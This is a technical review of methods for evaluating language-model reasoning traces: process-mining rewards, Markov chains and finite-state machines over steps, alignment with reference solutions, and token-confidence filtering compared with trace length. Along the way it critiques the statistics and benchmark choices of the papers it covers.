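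- In a synchronous move, the trace and the model take the same step.
- In a log-only move, the trace has a step that the model does not allow there.
- In a model-only move, the model requires a step that the trace lacks.

Synchronous moves usually count as 0 and the others as 1, so the total is an edit distance without substitutions. *I Will Survive* (2022) notes that finding the minimum total over all the sequences a model allows takes a lot of computation. A model with a loop allows infinitely many sequences, so programs use a shortest-path search instead of trying each one.

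Fitness turns the cost into a number from 0 to 1. For a trace $\sigma$ and a process model $M$,

$$\text{fitness}(\sigma, M) = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the best matching}}{|\sigma| + \text{length of the shortest sequence that } M \text{ allows}}$$

The denominator is the cost when no step in the trace is matched to a step in the model. Fitness can be high even when most traces don't follow the model exactly. In the reimbursement example, a model that allows only the most common sequence has a fitness of 0.8 over the whole log, although fewer than a third of the requests follow that sequence. The fitness is still high because most of the other requests share several of its steps.

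A flower model has a fitness of 1, so a second measure is needed to penalise models that allow too much. Van der Aalst and colleagues define precision as an average over the set $E$ of all events in the log:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{|en_L(e)|}{|en_M(e)|}$$

Here $en_M(e)$ is the set of activities that the model allows just before event $e$, and $en_L(e)$ is the set that occurred in the log after the same beginning. If the model allows four activities at a point where only one occurred, that event contributes 0.25. Before computing precision, the method replaces each trace with the allowed sequence that matches it best, so that every event has a definite place in the model. Two models of the reimbursement log both had a fitness of 1, but a very permissive one had a precision of 0.41 and a better one had 0.97.

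### A training reward built from conformance

Lee and colleagues used these two measures to train language models to solve mathematical problems. Their reward, TACReward, works as follows:

1. The model in training, here called the student, writes one or more solutions to a problem. A stronger teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, writes one.
2. Another language model turns each solution into an event log, giving every line one of 20 activity labels.
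3. The Inductive Miner builds a separate process model from each student trace.
4. A search program replays the teacher's trace on each of these process models and finds the cheapest matching.
5. The reward is the F1 score of fitness and precision, $2fp/(f+p)$, which is low if either one is low. The training program adds it to the rewards for a correct answer and a correct format.

In ordinary conformance checking, the process model is the standard and the recorded trace is tested against it. *AgentLTL* (2026), for example, checks agents' tool calls against written rules. In one of its examples, two runs of an agent that answers questions about code give the same correct answer, but one run never retrieves anything. Checking only the answer would miss this difference. TACReward reverses the usual roles, because its process model comes from the student and its recorded trace from the teacher.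 A log-only move therefore marks a step that the teacher took and the student left out.

Mining a model from a single trace is also unusual. With many cases, a discovery method can infer that two activities can happen in either order because both orders occur, but a single trace doesn't provide that evidence. Lee and colleagues argue that the mined model still captures ordering constraints, optional branches and loops. But if no label repeats, the miner has only one order to use, so it returns a plain sequence. Any flexibility in the model therefore has to come from repeated labels.

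The toy traces make the consequences visible. Let the teacher's trace be X (PCVA).

If the student writes Z (PVCA), the miner returns a model that allows only PVCA. The best matching leaves one step unmatched on each side, 2 in total. In the worst case, all 4 + 4 = 8 steps would be unmatched, so the fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The precision is 1, because a plain sequence never allows more than one next step.

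If the student writes Y (PCCCVA), the miner returns a model with P, then a loop on C, then V and A. This model allows the teacher's trace (PCVA), so the fitness is 1 even though Y has two extra steps. Only precision can show the difference. If the loop requires at least one C, the model allows two next steps (C or V) at one of the four points in the teacher's trace, and the precision is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.875. If the loop also allows C to be skipped, the model allows two next steps at two of the points, and the precision is 0.75.

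| Student trace | Fitness | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y, loop requires a C | 1 | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| Y, loop permits no C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Z | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |

With the looser loop, computing for longer and verifying too early get the same reward. A student trace with 50 computing steps also yields the same process model as Y, and so the same reward. Like plain DTW, TACReward does not detect the difference. The usual direction would, because with X as the process model, Y has a fitness of 0.8 and the trace with 50 computing steps has 0.14.

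In an appendix, Lee and colleagues argue against computing the edit distance between the two texts, because it counts surface edits and cannot separate missing or spurious steps from harmless reordering. This is a good objection to comparing raw text, but they give no experiment to support it, and it does not apply to edit distance on the labelled steps. For Z, dividing that distance by the total length of the two traces and subtracting the result from 1 gives the fitness (1 − 2/8 = 0.75). Process mining adds something only where labels repeat, and Lee and colleagues could have tested whether this matters by also running plain edit distance on the labels.

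### Did the reward improve the student?

Lee and colleagues added TACReward to four reinforcement learning algorithms and used each to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 240 steps. They averaged results over five benchmarks, including the calculus version of the 2025 Korean college entrance exam, and left out two others whose problems might have been in the model's training data.

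| Algorithm | Average without | Average with | Korean exam without | Korean exam with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3 | 20.8 | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| RLOO | 20.4 | 21.6 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 19.9 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 32.5 | 16.7 | 53.3 |

The 89% improvement that Lee and colleagues report for GSPO is too high because it compares averages over different sets of benchmarks. The average of 17.2 covers five benchmarks, while the average of 32.5 covers all seven, including two easier-to-inflate ones that they had meant to exclude. On the same five benchmarks, the average rises from 17.2 to 30.7, which is still a large gain.

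More than half of that gain comes from the Korean exam. Its scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that it has 30 questions and that the student went from 5 correct answers to 16. Without the exam, the average with GSPO still rises from 17.3 to 25.1. The exam also explains the loss with PPO, where the student fell from 11 correct answers to 7 while its average on the other four benchmarks rose slightly. The paper gives one score per setting, without error bars, and a few lucky or unlucky answers on a short exam can change these averages a lot.

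Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see which mattered. Across the five benchmarks, GSPO averages 24.3 with fitness alone, 26.7 with precision alone and 30.7 with both. Solutions were longer with fitness alone, as one would expect if only covering more of the teacher's steps counts, and shorter with precision alone. Removing the fixed list of 20 labels lowered the average to 25.7. Each part seems to help, but every reduced version still beats GSPO without the reward by at least 7 points.

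The student may benefit from matching the teacher's reasoning on the particular problem or from a general push towards orderly solutions. Scoring each student trace against the teacher's solution to a different problem would help to distinguish these explanations. Lee and colleagues report a related test with a smaller student. They replaced a teacher that was right on 94% of the training problems with one that was right on about 68%, and the student's score on MATH500 fell only from 49.8% to 44.2%. They conclude that a trace's structure is informative even when its answer is wrong. The result is also consistent with the structure containing little information about the particular problem.

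A longer run of 3,000 steps gave better absolute scores. A 7-billion-parameter model with some prior training in reasoning improved from 53.8% to 67.7% on OlympiadBench and from 66.7% to 83.3% on the Korean exam. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved less and scored slightly lower than before on two competition sets. These comparisons include no GSPO run without TACReward, so they do not isolate TACReward's contribution.

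A solution can earn a higher reward while covering less of what the teacher did. In one example from the paper, a problem about a number-erasing game, the model trained without TACReward produced a solution with a fitness of 0.78 and a precision of 0.20. The model trained with TACReward produced one with a fitness of 0.54 and a precision of 0.67. The reward rose from 0.32 to 0.60 because the second solution's process model allowed fewer alternatives.

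### Markov chains over step labels

A Markov chain is a much simpler model of normal reasoning. It assumes that the next label depends only on the current one, so an analyst can estimate it by counting how often one label follows another.

*PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fitted such chains to traces from four open-weight reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general problems. It split the traces at blank lines and used a language model to put each step into one of four categories. These correspond closely to the labels of the toy traces: setup and retrieval (P), analysis and computation (C), uncertainty and verification (V), and final answer (A). The table gives the probability of each next label, pooled over all models and benchmarks.

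| Current step | P next | C next | V next | A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.419 | 0.445 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| C | 0.079 | 0.715 | 0.147 | 0.060 |
| V | 0.119 | 0.320 | 0.438 | 0.124 |
| A | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.326 | 0.466 |

Computing is usually followed by more computing, and even a final answer is often followed by further checking. With these numbers, an analyst can calculate how unusual a trace is. The average surprise per step is

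$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(c_t \mid c_{t-1})$$

where $c_t$ is the label of step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the first step uses the probability of starting with that label (0.982 for P). X comes to 1.74 bits and Z to 2.27, so verifying before computing does look less normal. But Y comes to only 1.32 bits, and the trace with 50 computing steps to 0.58. By this measure, the runaway trace is the most ordinary of the four, because each further C is a likely continuation of the last. An analyst who wants to detect it has to look at the length of the runs as well. In this chain, a run of computing lasts 3.5 steps on average.

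Chang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect traces. In the incorrect ones, computing led to verification 4.1 percentage points more often, and verification led back to computing 5.9 points less often. They interpret this as failing models getting stuck in unproductive checking. However, they pooled all models and benchmarks. Hard benchmarks contribute more failures and may also call for more checking, so part of the difference could come from the problems rather than from faults in the traces.

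Chang and colleagues also divided the failures into traces with at least 100 steps and traces with fewer. The long traces returned to a final answer in a median of 8 separate episodes, compared with 3 in the short ones, which they connect with overthinking. But a longer trace has more room for such episodes, so the counts alone do not establish that long traces fail in a different way.

A test of prompts in the same study shows how weakly these patterns are tied to success. On 198 science questions, adding "Be concise" to the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter model raised the probability of going from computing to verification from 0.205 to 0.284. Asking it to explore several independent paths raised the probability to 0.331. In the earlier comparison, more frequent moves of this type were associated with failure, but here accuracy rose from 35.9% to 38.9% with the first prompt and 37.9% with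 the second. These gains of six and four questions are too small to show that the prompts helped, but they give no sign that the extra verification did harm.

A Markov chain can also use categories that a program finds by itself. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2025) grouped steps into five clusters using the hidden states of three small models, on six datasets covering mathematics, factual questions and common sense. They summarised each cluster by hand and found that traces move through the clusters in a fairly regular order, which they take as evidence of meaningful phases of reasoning.

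The method itself produces some of this order. Yu and colleagues describe each step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of a running total of matrices computed from all the tokens so far. No addition can lower these eigenvalues, so they grow along the trace whatever the text is about, and clusters based on them will tend to separate early steps from late ones. The hand-written names also fit the order poorly. On one dataset, the cluster named "Answer Synthesis" comes third on average, before "Scenario Description". Yu and colleagues do not test whether the chains predict errors.

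### Finite-state machines from agent runs

Agent runs suit this kind of model better than free-form reasoning does, because a tool call already has a name and needs no labeller. A finite-state machine consists of states and the permitted moves between them. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built these machines from twelve public datasets of agent runs, on tasks including software repair, web browsing and customer service.

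The program first builds a tree that contains every observed sequence. It then merges all points in the tree that come after the same activity and drops most moves that occur only once. The machine built from X and Y has a start state and one state each for P, C, V and A. It permits the moves P to C, C to C, C to V and V to A. It can replay both traces, but Z fails at its second step because the machine has no move from P to V.

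The machines have between 7 and 43 states. Counting how often runs take each move turns a machine into a Markov chain with a start state. Cho and colleagues confirm that the chain's predictions are practically identical to those of a model based on pairs of neighbouring activities. On five datasets, knowing the current state reduced the average surprise about the next activity from 2.44 bits to 0.93.

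Order matters in these runs. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the activities, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs on all eight real datasets with known outcomes. Smaller changes were harder to detect. The machines rejected between 61% and 98% of runs with one activity deleted, depending on the dataset. If an agent skips a check, and the activities before and after it also occur side by side in other runs, the machine won't reject the run for the omission.

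Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on four fifths of each dataset to predict whether a run would fail, and tested it on the rest. Its inputs included the number of visits to each state, and the message lengths and number of errors there. It also received five measures of surprise, including the average and the maximum. Its AUROC was 0.941 for customer service in telecommunications, 0.903 for web browsing and 0.894 for a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs.

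For SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, Cho and colleagues report several baselines:

| Information used on SWE-agent runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replay fitness alone | about 0.50 |
| Length alone | 0.659 |
| Length, entropy and activity counts | 0.720 |
| Measurements from the finite-state machine | 0.799 |

Replay fitness, here the share of a run's activities that the model can follow, predicts whether the run will succeed no better than guessing. The model was built from both successful and failed runs, so it also allows the moves that failing agents make, and a failed run can fit it as well as a successful one. The frequency of a run's moves is more informative, as are the lengths and errors recorded during the run.

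The advantage over activity counts also shrinks when the competing method gets better inputs. The same type of classifier, given all the available sequence features, scored 0.793 without the machine and 0.813 with it. The machine still helps, but much of the improvement from 0.720 seems to come from richer measurements.

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that can raise an alarm while an agent is still working. On SWE-agent, it raised an alarm after 32% of a run on average. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were right. Its F1 score was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that a monitor would get by raising an alarm on every run, because 84.3% of these runs fail. The AUROC, which does not reward guessing the more common outcome, was 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run, so the early signal is better than chance but weak.

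Normal behaviour may depend more on the task than on the language model. On the customer service benchmark, machines built separately for four language models shared most of their frequent moves. A failure classifier trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.877 on that model's runs and 0.786 on another model's. An analyst could therefore reuse a machine after switching models, with some loss of accuracy, as long as the tools and tasks stay the same.

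## Does closeness to a reference solution measure good reasoning?

The most common use of sequence alignment on reasoning traces is to compare a model's steps with those of a reference solution. Researchers hope to use this comparison to catch correct answers reached through bad steps, and to give partial credit for good steps before a mistake, without having an expert read every trace.

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) scores solutions to financial calculations in this way. The benchmark *oMeBench* scores descriptions of how organic reactions proceed, and *ToxReason* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations of how a chemical harms an organ. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* uses closeness to a reference as a reward for training a model to answer questions about medical images.

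| Study | Source of the reference | What counts as a match | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | A program that applies a financial formula | Similar wording and a result within 5% | DTW |
| *oMeBench* | Textbooks and reaction databases, checked by chemists | The same kind of step and the same or a similar molecule | Needleman-Wunsch |
| Park and colleagues | A database of causal pathways | Similar wording | Needleman-Wunsch |
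| *Improving Medical VQA* | Other language models | Similar wording | DTW |

### What counts as a match

Each problem in the financial benchmark comes from a short program that fills in random numbers and prints the solution step by step. Solutions average two steps at the easiest level and four at the hardest. For a step $a_i$ in the reference and a step $b_j$ in the model's trace, the similarity is

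$$s(i,j) = \cos(e(a_i), e(b_j)) \times m(i,j)$$

where $e$ is a sentence embedding and $m$ is 1 if the two steps' results agree within 5%, and 0 otherwise. The final score gives a weight of 0.9 to the DTW comparison, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 0.1 to whether the answer is right.

Multiplying by $m$ catches wrong results that are stated in familiar wording, which embeddings alone tend to miss. But a 5% tolerance is generous. At 4% a year compounded quarterly, $1,000 earns $82.86 in two years. A model that wrongly uses simple interest gets $80.00, which is only 3.5% too low, so the step still counts as a match.

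In *oMeBench*, the model labels each step as one of 30 kinds and writes the resulting molecule. A step with the wrong label gets no credit, even if the molecule is right. Steps that chemists consider more demanding count more. The penalty for a gap is only a millionth of a point, so it only breaks ties. Harmless extra steps therefore barely lower a model's score, but a model could also raise its score by listing many guesses.

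When similar molecules earned partial credit, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest of 15 models, with 51.3 out of 100 overall, 77.1 on easy reactions and 36.9 on hard ones. These scores depend on the scoring rule. In a test with 13 mostly older models, a different measure of molecular similarity raised GPT-4o's score from 5.4 to 15.2 but left the models' order unchanged, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

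Park and colleagues take their references from toxicology. In one pathway, a drug activates a hormone receptor, an enzyme becomes less active, the liver burns less fat, fat accumulates, and the patient develops fatty liver disease. The score depends on how finely a model divides its explanation. If a model covers these five events in three steps, at least two events are left unmatched, and the score cannot exceed 0.89 out of 1 even if all three matches are perfect.

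### Agreement with experts and with a language-model judge

Xie and colleagues asked financial experts to rate the reasoning in 100 responses from five models, then computed the Spearman correlation between the ratings and several automatic scores. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Their own score reached 0.655, compared with 0.434 for ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. A measure that matches steps without regard to order reached 0.604, so accounting for order added little.

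The 0.655 is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the weight of the final answer to maximise agreement with human ratings. A bigger problem is that the experts' ratings of the reasoning and of the final answer correlated at above 0.94. Good answers with bad reasoning must have been rare in this sample, so we can learn little from the test about whether the score can detect them.

In the full benchmark of 2,900 problems, most frontier models scored between 65 and 67, although they got 80% to 85% of the answers right. Xie and colleagues suggest that models can reach correct answers through faulty steps. But a correct step also loses points if its wording differs from the reference. Scoring a second expert's correct solutions would show how high a correct solution can score.

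The comparison between models also suggests that closeness to a reference solution is different from correctness. GPT-4.1 answered 85% of the problems correctly, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 answered 33%. Without the part of the score that depends on the final answer, their scores are only 7 points apart, at 63 and 56. WizardMath answered 41% correctly, more than Llama, but its total score was 24 against Llama's 54. Some of these differences may come from formatting, since the program has to find the steps before it can compare them.

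Park and colleagues checked their closeness scores against grades that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the same explanations. The overall grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.703 with the closeness scores and a Spearman correlation of 0.837. Pearson measures how well a straight line fits the two sets of scores. Computing both correlations from the paper's averages for 16 models and training set-ups gives nearly the same values, so the check concerns the ranking of models. Two scores can rank models similarly but still often differ on individual explanations.

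Even the rankings have a large exception. GPT-5 had a slightly lower closeness score than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B (0.475 vs. 0.484), but the judge graded GPT-5 much higher (5.4 vs. 4.5 out of 10).

Agreement between two automatic scores is useful evidence that neither is mostly noise, but it can't show that either measures sound reasoning, because both may be wrong in the same way. Here the judge was given the same reference pathway that the closeness score used. It marked down one explanation of fatty liver disease partly for mentioning inflammation and oxidative stress, which were not in the reference. If a reference leaves out a real mechanism, a model that includes it will score lower on both. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their pathways may not capture the full diversity of real toxicity. Ratings from toxicologists who had not seen the reference would be a better check.

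### Closeness as a training reward

A closeness score can be useful for training even if it measures reasoning poorly. *Improving Medical VQA* trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on six sets of questions about medical images. The reward is $\exp(-d)$, where $d$ is the DTW distance between the embedded steps of the model's trace and those of the reference, divided by the number of reference steps.

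| Training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitating the reference solutions | 59.8% |
| The same, then a reward for correct answers | 65.9% |
| The same, with the DTW reward added | 68.9% |

Adding the DTW reward raised accuracy on all six sets. Using Needleman-Wunsch instead gave similar results, and combining the two gave no further gain.

As with TACReward, better answers after training do not establish that the reward measures good reasoning. The training algorithm has the model write several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, a reward for correct answers is the same for every response and the model learns nothing from it. The DTW reward still varies, so the model can still learn from those responses. The sequence also includes the final answer, so a nearly correct answer earns more than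 a completely wrong one. A run that rewarded only the final answer's closeness to the reference would help separate these effects from any benefit of better reasoning, but the published comparison does not include one.

The references can also contain poor reasoning. Two vision-language models wrote them, and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, judged the steps. One reference describes the lower part of the right lung as displaced downwards, then concludes that the patient has a herniation of the right upper lobe. The answer is correct according to the dataset, but a model that imitates this trace learns a poor argument for it.

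Park and colleagues also used their closeness score as one of three training rewards for Qwen3-4B. After training, the model's closeness score rose from 0.484 to 0.720, and its average F1 score for predicting which organs a chemical harms rose from 61.8 to 71.4. The judge's grade for biological accuracy rose only from 5.1 to 5.6, so the model had become much better at following the reference pathways but only a little better at biology. GPT-5.1 received a higher grade, 6.4, with a closeness score of just 0.513.

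### Can the geometry of a trace predict closeness?

Writing a reference solution takes a lot of work, so it would be useful to estimate closeness without one. *The Shape of Reasoning* tests this on 180 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Eight open-weight models solved each problem. The references are solutions that mathematicians had posted on a community website.

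A program splits both texts into sentences or lines, embeds each one and matches them in order. The closeness score is the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs. The paper calls the method Smith-Waterman, but the pseudocode in its appendix does not reset negative scores to zero and traces the path back from the last cell, so the method is a global alignment, closer to Needleman-Wunsch.

The researchers then tried to predict this score from the model's trace alone, using two kinds of features. Topological features treat each step as a point, with similar steps close together. A program connects all pairs of points within a certain distance and gradually increases that distance. As the distance grows, clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The features record when these changes happen and how long the clusters and loops last. Graph features, which come from earlier work,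 group similar steps and draw an arrow for each move from one group to the next. These features include the number of loops and the average length of the shortest routes between groups.

| Predictors | Mean R² | Mean adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Graph features | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| Topological features | 0.236 | 0.112 |

R² is the share of the variation in closeness that the features account for. It rises with the number of features, even useless ones. With 180 traces per model, random numbers in place of the 25 independent topological features would give an R² of about 0.14 on average, and random numbers in place of the six graph features would give about 0.03. The topological features still do better than the graph features for seven of the eight models under adjusted R², which corrects for this, but they account for only about 11% of the variation. When a single formula has to fit all eight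 models, adjusted R² falls to 0.069 for the topological features and 0.030 for the graph features.

The paper concludes that better traces keep a coherent main line, include short and varied checks, and avoid large detours late in the trace. However, the regressions predict closeness to the posted solution, not whether the model's answer was correct. A trace with an original and valid proof scores poorly if its sentences differ from the reference. Closeness and the topological features are also computed from the same embeddings, so phrasing could affect both. One topological feature is essentially the number of steps, so some of the topological features' advantage may come from trace length. The paper also warns that a loop in the embeddings need not be a detour in the argument.

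### A valid solution by another route

The main objection to all these scores is that a problem can have several good solutions. In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the reference is Euclid's three steps (147, 21 and the answer 21). Another student factorises 1071 as 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 as 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, then multiplies the shared factors to get 21. A third follows Euclid's algorithm but swaps the digits at the end and answers 12.

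Suppose that two steps with the same result have a similarity of 0.8, so matching them adds 0.2 to the DTW cost, while any other pair adds 1. The financial benchmark's formula then gives:

| Solution | Answer | DTW cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorising | Correct | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| Euclid's algorithm with swapped digits | Wrong | 1.4 | 0.48 |

The wrong solution scores higher. Even a solution that uses the same method as the reference can score badly if its steps are in a different order. If the reference also factorised, but started with 462 instead of 1071, the factorising student would still get only 0.34. The order of those two steps doesn't matter mathematically, but DTW can't swap them.

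One remedy is to compare each trace with several references and keep the best score. With a second reference that factorises the numbers in the same order as the correct solution, that solution gets 0.82 and the wrong one stays at 0.48. This works well if experts can list all the reasonable approaches, but it still penalises a solution that nobody thought of. *The Shape of Reasoning* reports that its data include several solutions per problem, but it describes the method with a single reference text for each.

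Local comparison helps less. It can ignore a false start before the model finds the reference's approach, but it has only one step to match if two solutions share only their last step. It would also ignore the swapped digits at the end of the wrong solution.

Checking intermediate values makes the penalty for an alternative route harsher, because a different method usually has different intermediate values. An early slip can also make every later value wrong, even if the model reasons correctly from it. Xie and colleagues tried a softer rule that still gives credit for similar wording when the numbers differ. It agreed less well with the experts, at 0.592 compared with 0.640 for the strict rule, both without the bonus for the final answer. Problems with two to four steps and a standard formula may have few alternative routes for the softer rule to credit.

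### Where the order of steps is fixed

Closeness to a reference is a sounder measure when each step depends on the one before. In the Nazarov cyclization, one of the reactions in *oMeBench*, an acid must add a proton to the starting molecule before part of it can close into a ring. The ring then loses a proton and rearranges into the final product. The prompt already includes this product, so checking the outcome would reveal almost nothing about whether a model understands the reaction.

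The toxicity pathways also have a fixed causal order, but no fixed level of detail. One toxicologist might describe the loss of an enzyme's activity and the resulting fall in fat burning as two events, and another as one. Steps in a chemical mechanism are more clearly defined, because each ends with a specific molecule, so a gap in the comparison more likely means that the model left something out. Skipped steps accounted for about 21% of the errors that *oMeBench* found in Gemini 2.5 Pro's mechanisms, and mechanisms with more than five steps often lacked intermediates or rearrangements.

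## Do token confidence signals tell us more than the length of the trace?

Comparing a trace with a reference solution requires someone to write the reference first. A confidence signal needs no reference or step labels, because a program can record it while the model writes. Researchers mostly use such signals to choose among many traces for one problem. The usual way to combine the traces is majority voting, which picks the most common answer. If low confidence marks bad traces, dropping them should improve the vote.

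However, wrong traces also tend to be longer than correct ones, and length is easy to measure. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that picking the shortest of several responses consistently gave better results than picking the longest. A confidence score is only worth computing to detect wrong traces if it adds information that length doesn't provide.

### From probabilities to a signal

Most of this work uses the negative mean log-probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens at each position:

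$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_t^{(j)}$$

Here $p_t^{(j)}$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $t$, and $k$ is usually 20. High confidence values mean the model is certain. With $k = 3$, for example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very small probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large, so almost all of the 3.08 comes from the two unlikely tokens.

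By contrast, the negative log-probability of the written token, the simplest measurement in the divisor example, is high when the model is unsure. Both measurements concern the next token, so a model can be sure of every word in a sentence and still be wrong about the answer.

### DeepConf: a moving average and a minimum

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method called DeepConf. They argued that the average over a whole trace can hide a short breakdown, so they averaged over a sliding window of $w$ tokens, usually 2,048, and used the lowest window as the trace's score:

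$$s = \min_t \; \frac{1}{w} \sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} c_i$$

With a window of 2, the values 6, 5, 2, 3, 6, 6 have moving averages of 5.5, 3.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 6. The score is the lowest of these, 2.5, while the whole trace averages 4.7. A trace shorter than the window is treated as a single window, so its score is its average.

DeepConf can also score a trace by the average confidence of its lowest 10% of windows, or of its last 2,048 tokens (tail confidence). It then keeps the top 10% or 90% of the finished traces and weights each trace's vote by its score. It can also stop traces early, by using 16 completed traces to set a threshold and stopping any later trace whose current window falls below it.

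Filtering traces by confidence can raise accuracy substantially. With 512 traces per problem, keeping the 10% with the highest tail confidence raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT25, a set of problems from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. It also raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME25, the 2025 AIME. But the same filter lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT25 and made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B's on AIME25. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models being overconfident on problems they get wrong.

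Early stopping cut the number of tokens gpt-oss-120b generated on AIME25 by 84.7% and was slightly more accurate than the full vote. Part of this reduction comes from a separate rule that stops sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agrees on an answer.

### Chronos: a network that learns the pattern

A moving average gives every token in the window the same weight. *Chronos* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small convolutional neural network with learned weights. The network slides short filters along the confidence signal, multiplies each stretch by these weights and adds up the results. The filters have several lengths, between 10 and 160 tokens, so that the network can respond to both brief dips and longer trends. It takes the signal over the last 2,048 tokens and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

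Zhang and colleagues trained the network on AIME problems from 2000 to 2023, with 32 traces per problem and a label for whether each final answer was right. To answer a new question, a program scores 128 traces, keeps the top 10% (12 traces) and chooses the answer with the largest total score:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i \in \text{top } 10\%} \hat{y}_i \, \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the score of trace $i$ and $a_i$ is its answer. The table shows accuracy on AIME25, HMMT25 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.

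| Model | Benchmark | Majority vote | DeepConf | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | AIME25 | 37.50 | 40.21 | 44.17 |
| | HMMT25 | 16.67 | 25.21 | 27.92 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 33.96 | 36.88 | 39.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME25 | 86.67 | 85.83 | 86.67 |
| | HMMT25 | 60.62 | 67.08 | 74.38 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 70.83 | 68.96 | 71.25 |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME25 | 83.96 | 86.46 | 88.75 |
| | HMMT25 | 68.75 | 73.13 | 76.04 |
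| | GPQA-Diamond | 67.92 | 70.21 | 71.25 |

Chronos's largest gain over majority voting is on HMMT25 with Qwen3-4B, where it reached 74.38% compared with 60.62%. With the same model, it only tied with majority voting on AIME25 and gained 0.42 points on GPQA-Diamond. Each test set has 30 questions, so the largest gain amounts to about four more correct answers. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment 16 times, which reduces the noise from sampling traces. But every repeat used the same questions and drew from the same pool of traces, so the noise from having so few questions remains.

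The paper does not compare Chronos with choosing traces by length. In its one detailed example, the correct trace scores 0.90 and the wrong one 0.01, but the wrong trace is also about twice as long, so picking the shorter one would have worked too.

### Comparing DeepConf with length

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) compares DeepConf's token confidence signals with trace length. A distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 traces for each of 200 problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. That gave 8,000 traces of at most 8,192 tokens each.

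Mallappa computed the AUROC for each problem and averaged the results. Only problems with both correct and wrong answers counted, which left 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K.

It matters to compare traces within a problem because a score that only measures difficulty can look like a good detector when all the problems are pooled. This effect can be large. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) used 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 traces and predicted each attempt's success from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace.

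Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, predicted correctness from features such as the slope of a trace's uncertainty, with AUROCs of up to 0.807. But they generated only one trace per problem, so their results don't show whether these features detect traces that are going wrong or problems that are hard.

To find out what DeepConf's score tells us beyond trace length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length. Mallappa then fitted a straight line to predict the adjusted score from the adjusted log length, and computed the AUROC of the residuals, the part of the score that the line does not explain.

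| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length is clearly better than DeepConf's score on MATH500 and about equal to it on GSM8K. Once length is removed, what remains of the score is no better than chance on either benchmark. With only 31 usable problems, the 95% interval for that remainder on MATH500 runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so the score may still contribute modestly there.

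Confidence may still be related to correctness despite this result. When a problem is hard for a model, the trace may well be longer and the token confidence lower. But in that case the length already indicates the difficulty, and measuring it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

### Why the lowest window falls as a trace grows

A longer trace gives the moving average of token confidence more chances to reach a low value, even if nothing is wrong with the reasoning. Similarly, the lowest of two dice rolls is 2.5 on average, while the lowest of ten is 1.2.

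The lowest window average still depends on the length of the trace, even though each window covers 2,048 tokens, because the confidence signal drifts slowly up and down and a moving average preserves slow drifts. If each token's confidence varied independently of its neighbours, averaging would shrink the variation by a factor of about 45, the square root of 2,048, and the lowest average would hardly depend on length.

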